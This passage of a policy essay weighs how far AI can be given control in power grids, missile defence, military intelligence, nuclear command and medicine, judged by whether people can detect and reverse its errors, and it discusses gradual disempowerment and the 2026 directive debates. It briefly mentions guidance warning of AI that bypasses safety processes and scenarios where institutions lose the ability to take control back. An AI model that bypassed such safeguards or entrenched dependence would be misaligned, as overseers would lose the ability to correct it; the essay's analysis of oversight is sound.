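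Ordinary relays can miss a fallen wire because the current is too small, and the wire may start a fire or kill someone. If a neural network disconnects a local line by mistake, a neighbourhood loses power until a crew has checked the line. Risking that outage to prevent a fire or a death is reasonable on a small line with few customers. On a major transmission line during a heatwave, the same mistake could start a cascade of outages, so permission to disconnect should depend on the line and the state of the grid as well as on the model's accuracy.

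The official guidance is cautious. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies tell owners to manage risks including models that become less accurate as the plant changes and AI that bypasses safety processes. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper cites the grid's growing complexity as one reason for the interest in AI.

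Avoiding a bypass on a grid requires both a person in the control room and relays that can disconnect a line whatever the AI does. The AI must not be able to change the relays' settings or disable them. The circuit added to the Therac-25 provided the same protection. With this protection, a wrong command from the AI could still cause an outage, but it would be less likely to destroy a transformer.

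The boundary protects equipment better than it protects supply, as Spain's badly chosen settings showed. AI could help without acting on the live grid, by comparing the settings of thousands of power plants and flagging plants that might disconnect too early. Engineers would have weeks to check each proposed change, and they should use that time, because a wrong setting can go unnoticed for years until the next disturbance.

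Handing AI the faster decisions would require evidence from emergencies that have hardly ever happened. European records from before April 2025 would have given a model no example of a collapse like Spain's. Simulations can fill only part of this gap. When the task force published its report, its model of the 2003 cascade matched the measurements only up to 16:10:40, and the investigators doubted that anyone could ever fully prove what came next. An AI tested in that simulation would have had reliable practice for the hour in which people could also have acted, but much less for the final minutes, when people could not have acted in time.

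## Missile defence and military intelligence

Judged by reversibility alone, missile defence would come near the end of the order, because the deaths of an aircraft's crew cannot be undone if a battery hits it by mistake. Armies still automated it early, since an incoming missile leaves people only seconds to act. Protective relays on a power grid also act faster than people can, but if a relay disconnects a healthy line, staff can usually switch it back on.

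### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system of radars, launchers and control stations that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify the objects that the radar detects and, as MIT Technology Review explains, show them to operators as icons on a screen. It also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no assigned role against aircraft. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

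On 22 March 2003 (some reports give the 23rd), a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado bomber for an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft returned from a mission over Baghdad. The battery was protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Its crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, The Times reported in *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

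US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's faulty identification transponder. It found that the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The crew could not tell an aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy aircraft, since neither sends the right reply.

Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence headquarters, which also labelled the jet's path a missile track. Patriot missiles then shot it down, killing the pilot. If the headquarters was using the battery's own data, its agreement was not independent confirmation.

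People knew about the Tornado soon after it was lost, so detection was quicker than with the Therac-25, but it did not prevent the loss of the second aircraft.

McCarthy's MIT thesis analyses the Tornado accident using a model by Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents. The model traces accidents to weak controls across a whole system rather than to one broken part. The Defense Science Board's findings fit that approach. The identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Links between radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

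### A low error rate and many friendly aircraft

The Patriot did very well at its main task. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. That is one mistake in 20,500 flights, an excellent result by the standards of most tests, but the two aircraft also made up 18% of the eleven targets, counting the nine missiles.

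The same error rate would matter much less in a heavier missile war. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, about 0.2% of the targets would be friendly. The Board similarly said that the Patriot's automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and it recommended more operator involvement and control.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, doubted that giving operators more control would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. They need much deeper training to do this, and a crew that learns mainly to follow the display will probably follow it in an emergency too.

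The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. After firing, they had only until the interceptor arrived to correct a mistake. If the interceptor took 15 seconds to arrive, and the crew could have destroyed it in flight within 10 seconds of deciding to, they would have had five seconds to discover their mistake, with nothing on the screen to reveal it. In practice they would have learned of it only after the aircraft was lost, so the time margin was negative.

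A modern AI model might classify radar tracks better than the Patriot's software did, especially if it could also use flight plans and data from other radars, but proving that it was good enough would be difficult. An army that wanted fewer than 1% of its targets to be friendly in a war like that of 2003 could accept only one mistake in about 450,000 flights. To be 95% confident of that rate, it would need about 1.35 million flights without a mistake, or 33 wars of the same size. Simulated flights are cheaper, but a simulation may leave out the broken transponders and poor radio links that mattered in Iraq.

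### How Directive 3000.09 treats autonomous weapons

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It first appeared in 2012, so it did not apply to the Patriots in Iraq. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes supervised autonomy, in which an operator watches the weapon and can override it, as well as weapons that nobody watches.

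The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sends some weapons to senior officials for review:

| Kind of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No |
| Operator-supervised: defends bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles and ships, against time-critical or saturation attacks, and selects only materiel targets | No |
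| Operator-supervised: defends deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and selects only materiel targets | No |
| Autonomous, but uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

"Materiel" means military equipment, and a saturation attack is one with more incoming weapons than the defenders can easily handle. Development and fielding each require approval from three officials. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same for both. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

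Exempt weapons skip only the extra review by senior officials. They still have to go through realistic testing and the ordinary approval process, and their operators need training, clear information about what the system is doing and a way to switch it off.

### The exception for fast local defence

A Patriot battery protecting an airfield against missiles seems to fit the exception for local defence almost exactly. The best argument for the exception is that failing to fire can also kill people. Suppose that a missile would kill ten people on the airfield, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill its crew of two. If the only choices are to fire or not, firing saves lives on average whenever the target has more than a one-in-six chance of being a missile. In Iraq, nine of the eleven targets were missiles, so under these assumptions even a battery with that record would save more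 lives by firing than by never firing.

Prior approval is of little use in a saturation attack, because if 20 missiles arrive within a minute, one operator has three seconds for each. The exception allows the machine to target only equipment, and only to defend something nearby. The directive states that making failures less harmful does not mean "never engaging targets".

People also make this kind of mistake. In a third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board investigated, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

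The argument against the exception is that it relies on supervision where supervision is least likely to work. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators of a battery with a negative time margin can't do this once the missile is in the air. They can still stop a second wrong shot, which matters a lot in a long attack but does not help the first aircraft.

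Limiting the exception to materiel also protects people less than it seems to, because an aircraft counts as materiel even when it has a crew. The machine can target the aircraft and kill the crew without selecting a person as its target. Limiting the exception to uncrewed targets would be stricter, but it would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the Patriots had classified both as missiles.

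Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the coalition controlled the skies over Iraq, so almost any aircraft there was American or British. If the Patriot could not tell a missile from an aircraft, he said, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

This would have done little harm where the threat was an aircraft, but both shootdowns began with what appeared to be a missile. A better restriction would use information independent of the Patriot's classification. The Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, in which a battery would presumably hold fire unless it had strong evidence of an attack. If an anti-radiation missile appears to be approaching, a battery can also switch off its radar, which may make the missile miss. This leaves the battery blind only until it switches the radar back on.

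The exception also applies regardless of how many friendly aircraft are nearby. A weapon that has gone through senior review needs a new review if its intended operating environment changes substantially, but an exempt weapon does not, although the armed services must still monitor whether the change calls for more testing. The Patriot's problem in Iraq was largely a change of this kind, because its protocol was suited to heavy attack and it was operating among many friendly aircraft instead.

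Letting a battery fire automatically at missiles during a heavy attack makes sense, but the permission should lapse when the attack ends or friendly flights resume. A commander can change the operating mode in minutes, whereas a senior review before fielding might happen years before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

### The directive in 2026

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. No new text seems to be public yet, so the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can check.

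The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. But it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends. Only the military could then override the system. This would prevent a supplier from switching off a weapon in battle, but it would also prevent a supplier from stopping a model after discovering a dangerous fault, unless the government agrees.

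According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Congress has also enacted a provision on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, as recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

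Critics disagree about what the update should change. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that that version added clarifications and a flow chart but no major new limits. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that strike those targets.

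CSIS also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. Its evidence is mixed, since it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but also concludes that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. Its proposal that the US military experiment with autonomy in its own training and exercises is easier to accept. A drone that selects the wrong target in an exercise without live weapons harms nobody, and engineers can study the error. The results would be weaker evidence of how the drone would perform in war, where an enemy tries to deceive it.

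While this debate continues, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it in the autumn, and two months later Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners had received their first deadlines.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Most military AI summarises reports, interprets data and suggests targets rather than firing weapons, and a person decides what to do. The four criteria seem to favour such systems, because an error in a report harms nobody until someone acts on it.

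In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September. According to Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, the analyst who wrote the report relied on false claims from an AI model.

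In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) recounts that the military prepared to board the ship and that planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

Retelling CNN's story in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), China's state-run Global Times (环球时报) reported that American officials found the error when they re-checked the intelligence just before armed troops were due to go in. Keating, however, writes that CNN's story doesn't establish how the error was found or exactly how the analyst had used the AI. If a compulsory check caught it, the military has a safeguard that works but comes very late, whereas if one official happened to have doubts, the next false report may get through.

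In the ship case, people had far more time than the Patriot crew, because planning an operation takes much longer than a minute. Anyone involved could have asked for the original evidence. The time margin was positive but small, because detection took up nearly all of the available time. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the facts, and the staff appear to have spent most of it preparing to act on them.

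Bad intelligence predates AI. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of false claims about weapons of mass destruction. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been officers who did not question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see its origin. Unlike an analyst who invents a source, one who copies a chatbot's false claim may believe it and defend it sincerely.

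### Approval when the AI supplies the facts

Humans approved the boarding plan at every stage, as far as anyone has reported. No AI had authority to send planes or troops. But if every approver relied on the false claim that the ship carried nuclear components, they were checking whether a boarding made sense on that assumption. Their judgment may well have been reasonable, but thinking harder about the plan could not have corrected the mistake.

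More approvers would not have helped much either. Suppose a commander receives three reports, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the reports are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If all three repeat one chatbot's answer, that chance is one in ten, though the commander may feel just as sure. An insulin pump wearer has the same problem when they confirm a false reading by checking the same sensor again.

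An approver keeps control only if they can check some of the facts without relying on the AI. For the ship, a second analyst could have opened and read a photograph, an intercepted message or a cargo document for the approver. A useful rule would require every report to mark which claims came from an AI, and would forbid any operation based on a marked claim until someone had traced the claim to an original source. The rule would be easy to follow when a ship is days from port, but much harder during an air campaign.

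Keating gives two examples of that pressure. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli personnel in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members as bombing targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. On the first day of the war with Iran, the United States struck about 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and recommends targets. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data, and Maven's role is still disputed.

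A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each takes ten minutes to check, the checks require about 167 hours of work, or seven people working around the clock. An army can provide that many staff, and it can check many targets before a war begins. But the checks also need current information, because rereading an old database entry for ten minutes would not reveal that a building had become a school. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported similar concerns from a hearing in Washington that September.

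After Minab, Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could catch an entry that conflicts with newer data elsewhere in the system. If nobody has collected newer data, a second review by the same system will probably reach the same result.

Directive 3000.09 would not subject most of these systems to senior review. It covers only weapon systems, which excludes a chatbot that an analyst uses. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review. A weapon can find, identify and prioritise potential targets by itself and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. The exemption depends on the operator's decision being a real check, but the decision may be close to a formality for someone who sees only the AI's recommendation and has a minute to respond. The military's safety standard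 is stricter here, since it puts displays that demand an immediate response in the same category as software that controls hazardous machinery.

CSIS's wider definition would not close this gap, because it covers only software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A single click by a person would still exclude Lavender or Maven. The update could instead base the level of review on how long the approver has and what independent evidence they can see. A target list that staff check against recent photographs over two days would then need less review than one they approve in a minute from the AI's summary.

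### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for never handing control to AI. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. If an AI launched one because of a false warning, the other country would detect a real attack and might retaliate within minutes, and the exchange could destroy both countries.

In September 1983, a computerised Soviet early-warning system showed an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Like McDermid's judge who can consult case law, Petrov had knowledge that did not come from the machine.

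Even a very reliable automatic system would be hard to justify. A system with a 1% chance each year of launching on a false alarm would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50 years. No country could test the system properly, because the false alarms that matter most are the ones its designers did not foresee.

Speed is a weaker argument for automating nuclear launch than for automating missile defence. An interceptor that fires in time can stop the missile and save the people below. A nuclear launch in response to a warning does not stop the warheads already on their way, although it might destroy some of the enemy's remaining weapons. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can also wait until the attack is certain and still retaliate. An attack might kill everyone with authority to order a launch, but a government can deal with that risk without automation by deciding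 in advance which people would take over.

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating traces this position to the idea that a person should make the final choice, which also makes Petrov's story attractive. The statement is valuable because two rivals accepted the same limit before either had an obvious reason to break it. But it is a political statement, and neither country can easily inspect the other's command system.

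Keating objects that a person's approval does not remove the danger. The report about the Chinese ship could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers even if both governments had kept their promise and no AI had authority over a weapon. People tend to trust automated systems too much and to overlook problems that the systems have not flagged, which researchers call automation bias. Petrov is famous because he did neither, but another officer might have reported an attack.

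AI could make it harder for an officer in Petrov's position to recognise a false alarm. Petrov doubted the warning he saw partly because it showed so few missiles. An AI that combined satellite data, intercepted messages and troop movements might present the same false alarm with a plausible explanation for the small number. If it also summarised the evidence for the officer's superiors, they would have no separate reason to doubt it. The same technology could help by searching for signs that a warning was false, but only if officers did not treat its failure to find any as proof of an attack.

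The ban on AI launch authority should therefore come with a rule about evidence. Before a president is told of a probable attack, at least two kinds of sensor should have detected it separately, and officers should be able to see the original readings without an AI's summary. The United States and China could each adopt this rule without waiting for the other, since each is endangered by false alarms in its own system.

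## Whether people can take the work back

A government that has never let AI launch a missile only has to keep refusing. A hospital or power company may have the harder task of taking back work that machines have done for years, which requires people who still know how to do it and equipment that lets them. Ukrainian power companies had both in 2015 and restored supply within hours. Polish doctors, on the other hand, seem to have become worse at finding growths on their own within three months of starting to use AI.

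### How Ukraine restored its power

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers also disabled communication devices at substations, so operators could not reconnect everything from the control room.

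Staff drove to the substations instead and closed the circuit breakers by hand. Power came back within one to six hours, but the companies needed months to recover their computer systems fully, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes. NDTV reported that the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later. A fallback may therefore have to last for months, and running by hand for one night with everyone working overtime does not show that a company can do this.

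The breakers had hand controls, enough crews were close enough to reach them, and the operators knew the network because they had been running it until that afternoon. The job was also easier than Spain's in 2025, because the rest of the national grid stayed up and crews only had to reconnect customers to it, while Spain had to restart its whole grid.

A power company that automates its substations may keep the hand-operated switches but cut the crews who use them. Remote control saves money partly because nobody has to drive to the substation. Suppose a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive. Ten crews could reconnect 30 substations in three hours, but three crews would take ten hours. Crews can't replace protective relays at all, because relays have to act in a fraction of a second.

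Whether a more automated grid could recover in the same way therefore depends on whether its owner has kept breakers that work by hand and staff who can operate them. A regulator could check by counting those breakers and the staff who have operated one in the past year. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and to prepare to run the grid in separate islands while they replace damaged equipment.

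The recovery in Ukraine is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the machines there carried out switching commands that people chose. When the staff lost remote control, they were still practiced in making those choices. If an AI had chosen the switching for ten years, the crews could still have closed a breaker, but they might not have known which one to close first.

### Why taking over gets harder

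The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She looked mainly at chemical plants and similar facilities, where designers automate what they can and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need to be "more rather than less skilled" than average. But automation has removed the daily practice that would have kept them skilled.

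An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. One who is out of practice overcorrects, so the process swings around the target and the operator struggles to tell whether a fault in the plant or their own handling is the cause. They also gradually forget how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often.

Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. If stopping an AI safely means running the process by hand, and the supervisor needs the same preparation, overriding the AI takes at least that long.

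The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. The people who supervised the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which their successors could not be expected to have. A handover might therefore pass every test for 20 years and become very hard to reverse when the last of the older staff retire. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most money spent on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. A company that buys a more reliable AI would then have to spend more on training people to take over, though it probably expects to spend less.

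Judgement may fade before manual skill does. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites tests of airline pilots who had used autopilots for years. Their hand-flying had held up well, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they understood the aircraft's situation. A power company whose drills covered only closing breakers would miss the same weakness in its staff.

### Polish doctors without their AI

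In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres began using it routinely in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

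*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the study's results for 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies. Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

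A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres that winter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Centres that had not yet received the software would have made a useful comparison. If their detection rates had fallen in the same months, AI would have been an unlikely cause.

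Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have looked less carefully because they had got used to the software's help. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspects over-reliance was part of the cause. This matters for reversing a handover, because a doctor might become attentive again within weeks but need much longer to relearn a skill.

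A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Each doctor worked without it, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274, plus 1,739 with AI |
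| Time of the second measurement | While the centres were using AI for other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors, before and after | None took part | 31.9% and 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would make this handover easy to reverse.

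But the trial is too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, its results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14. The less experienced doctors also had many more months to improve, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

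In all three studies the AI only pointed things out, and the doctor still examined the patient. The studies therefore can't show what would happen to doctors who handed over the whole examination and got no practice.

### How long it takes to rebuild a skill

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of when such losses become permanent. It describes how a person's skill, H, changes over time:

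**dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD**

H runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The first part of the equation describes learning, which happens at a speed set by α and depends on practice (1 − D) and on how much skill the person already has. The second part describes forgetting, at a speed set by β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill learn a little. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

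In the simulations, people keep over 80% of their skill as long as the AI is less than 80% as good as an expert, but only 16% when it is 90% as good. If they have to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, they end with 92% more skill than in the baseline simulation.

These figures are very uncertain. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting in colonoscopy at 2% a week to match the Polish result. That rate produces a 21% loss in 12 weeks only if doctors never work without AI, but the Polish doctors did 648 colonoscopies without it in that time.

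In the model, lost skill is also nearly impossible to regain, because ε is assumed to be so small. Real beginners learn faster because they have teachers. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, which takes about seven months at ten a week.

The supply of teachers may therefore matter more than any one doctor's memory. Suppose a country needs 1,000 endoscopists, each can train two more a year, and the new ones can teach the year after. A country with 100 left reaches its target within three years, and one with 10 left needs five. A country with none would have to find teachers abroad or work out the skill again. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes the term "reversibility threshold" for the point beyond which normal institutions can't rebuild what people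 have lost. In this example, the country reaches the threshold only when hardly any teachers are left, so its recovery time would give little warning that the threshold was near.

### When many sectors depend on AI at once

A hospital that has lost its experts can borrow some from another hospital that has kept its own. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if dependence spread everywhere, a hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI would take over work and decisions in the economy, culture and government step by step. Institutions would need people less and slowly stop serving their interests. The process would become effectively irreversible, even though no AI ever suddenly seized power.

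Handovers to AI that are each reversible on their own could be irreversible together if they rely on the same backup. Suppose 20 hospitals each need ten extra staff to work without AI, and all have a contract with the same agency, which has 50 people. Each hospital's plan works when tested alone, and the agency could supply five hospitals on the same day. But if a fault in a shared model forces all 20 to switch off their AI at once, they need 200 people, and 15 hospitals may get nobody.

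Fallbacks in different sectors also depend on one another. A hospital working on paper still needs electricity, and the crews who restore it need telephones and fuel. So the chance that a sector can't switch back, which is fixed in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, would rise as other sectors hand over control.

An organisation may also be able to switch off its AI but be afraid to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to intervene, yet have no workable alternative to the AI. On this view, it matters whether the organisation can reverse the delegation in practice, not just whether it has a formal right to.

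Critics doubt that this ends with everyone losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that the convincing versions of that outcome require either AI that doesn't pursue what people want or a few people gaining power over the rest. People would still own the companies and the AI systems and receive the income from them. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that all humans would become powerless, but it does less to answer the worry about dependence, because people can own a power company without knowing which breaker to close.

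According to the notes, it could also be a grave mistake not to hand control to a well-behaved AI that is more competent than people. Some irreversible handovers are harmless. Hardly anyone regrets that telephone companies can no longer connect every call by hand. But people would need much stronger evidence that an AI was well behaved before handing it work they could not take back.

Another objection is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges. Jedlička similarly argues that the gradual scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance, which could slow or reverse a trend. This is persuasive for harms that people can see, such as lost jobs. Lost skill is harder to see because the work still gets done while the AI is running. The Polish fall was detected only because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, which made it possible to measure how the doctors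 did alone. Protesters might force a hospital to switch off its AI, but that would not restore its doctors' skills.

Gradual disempowerment remains a forecast, and neither Ukraine nor the colonoscopy studies are an example of it. The narrower claim, that different organisations rely on the same fallbacks, is easier to check. A regulator could ask each organisation which people and suppliers it would turn to without AI, then count how often the same names appear.

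### Drills, retained staff and periods without AI

A drill is the most direct test of whether a handover is reversible. An organisation can switch off its AI without warning on a quiet day, then measure how long staff take to restore the service and how much of the work they can do. Organisations that would call on the same agency for help should hold some drills together. Bainbridge warns that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

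A company doesn't have to keep enough staff to do all the work. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 prescription renewals a day and a person can handle 100. Replacing the AI would take 100 people, but if only 1,000 of the renewals are urgent, ten people can cover those while the company finds help with the rest. The ten have to do real renewals regularly, or they will get out of practice, like the operators Bainbridge described. A second AI from another supplier would be a cheaper fallback, but it might have the same faults as the first.

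Regular periods without AI keep people in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. In medicine, however, this practice may harm patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. If such doctors went without AI for one patient in five, they might miss polyps in about 15 more of every 1,000 patients, and some of those polyps could become cancers.

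Doctors could get practice and still have AI's help by inspecting a section of bowel alone, recording what they find, then turning on the software and looking again. The examination would take longer, but the clinic would continuously learn what its doctors miss without AI. Park and colleagues describe an experiment with students that supports this kind of design. Students who had unrestricted use of the AI model GPT-4 scored 17% lower on later exams without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints but not direct answers caused no such decline.

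When an AI has to act within seconds, staff can't assess the situation before it does, but they can practise on recordings. A power company could show its operators the readings from last week's disturbance, ask what they would have switched, and only then show them what the AI did.

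## Rules that already grade autonomy by reversibility

Drills and spare staff cost money every year and may never be needed, so many organisations will keep them only if a rule requires it. Under several rules that apply across sectors, how much oversight an AI system needs already depends on whether people can override it or undo what it did. None of these rules sets an order in which sectors should hand over control.

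### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Annex III lists some of these uses, in areas such as employment, border control and the courts. The European Commission can add a use to the list if it falls within an area already covered and poses at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the listed uses. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging that risk.

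Two of the factors the Commission must consider resemble criteria in the sequencing proposal. One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a harmful decision. The other is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. None of the factors concerns how soon the harm follows or whether anyone would notice it. The Commission also considers harm that a use has already caused, but it relies largely on reports, so a use whose harm stays hidden will look safer than it is.

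Under the reversibility criterion, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". An allergy pill that makes a patient drowsy for a day and an overdose that kills would therefore both count as not easily reversible, despite the very different harm to the patient. So would a disability benefit that an office wrongly stops and repays two weeks later, assuming that stopping it affects a fundamental right.

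A ranking based on this criterion would therefore have only two levels, one for harm to health, safety or rights and one for all other harm. Every candidate would fall into the first, because a use can join the list only if it threatens health, safety or rights. The Commission would have to separate candidates by other criteria, such as how intense the harm is and how many people it affects.

On a more generous reading, the criterion has some effect. Suppose an AI marks exams, and teachers have a week to correct the grades before they become final. A wrong grade that a teacher corrects in that week has harmed nobody, so the exclusion would not apply. It would apply if the grade immediately cost a student a university place. On this reading, correcting an error before it does harm counts under Article 7, but repairing the harm afterwards does not. This is close to a test of whether the time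 margin is positive.

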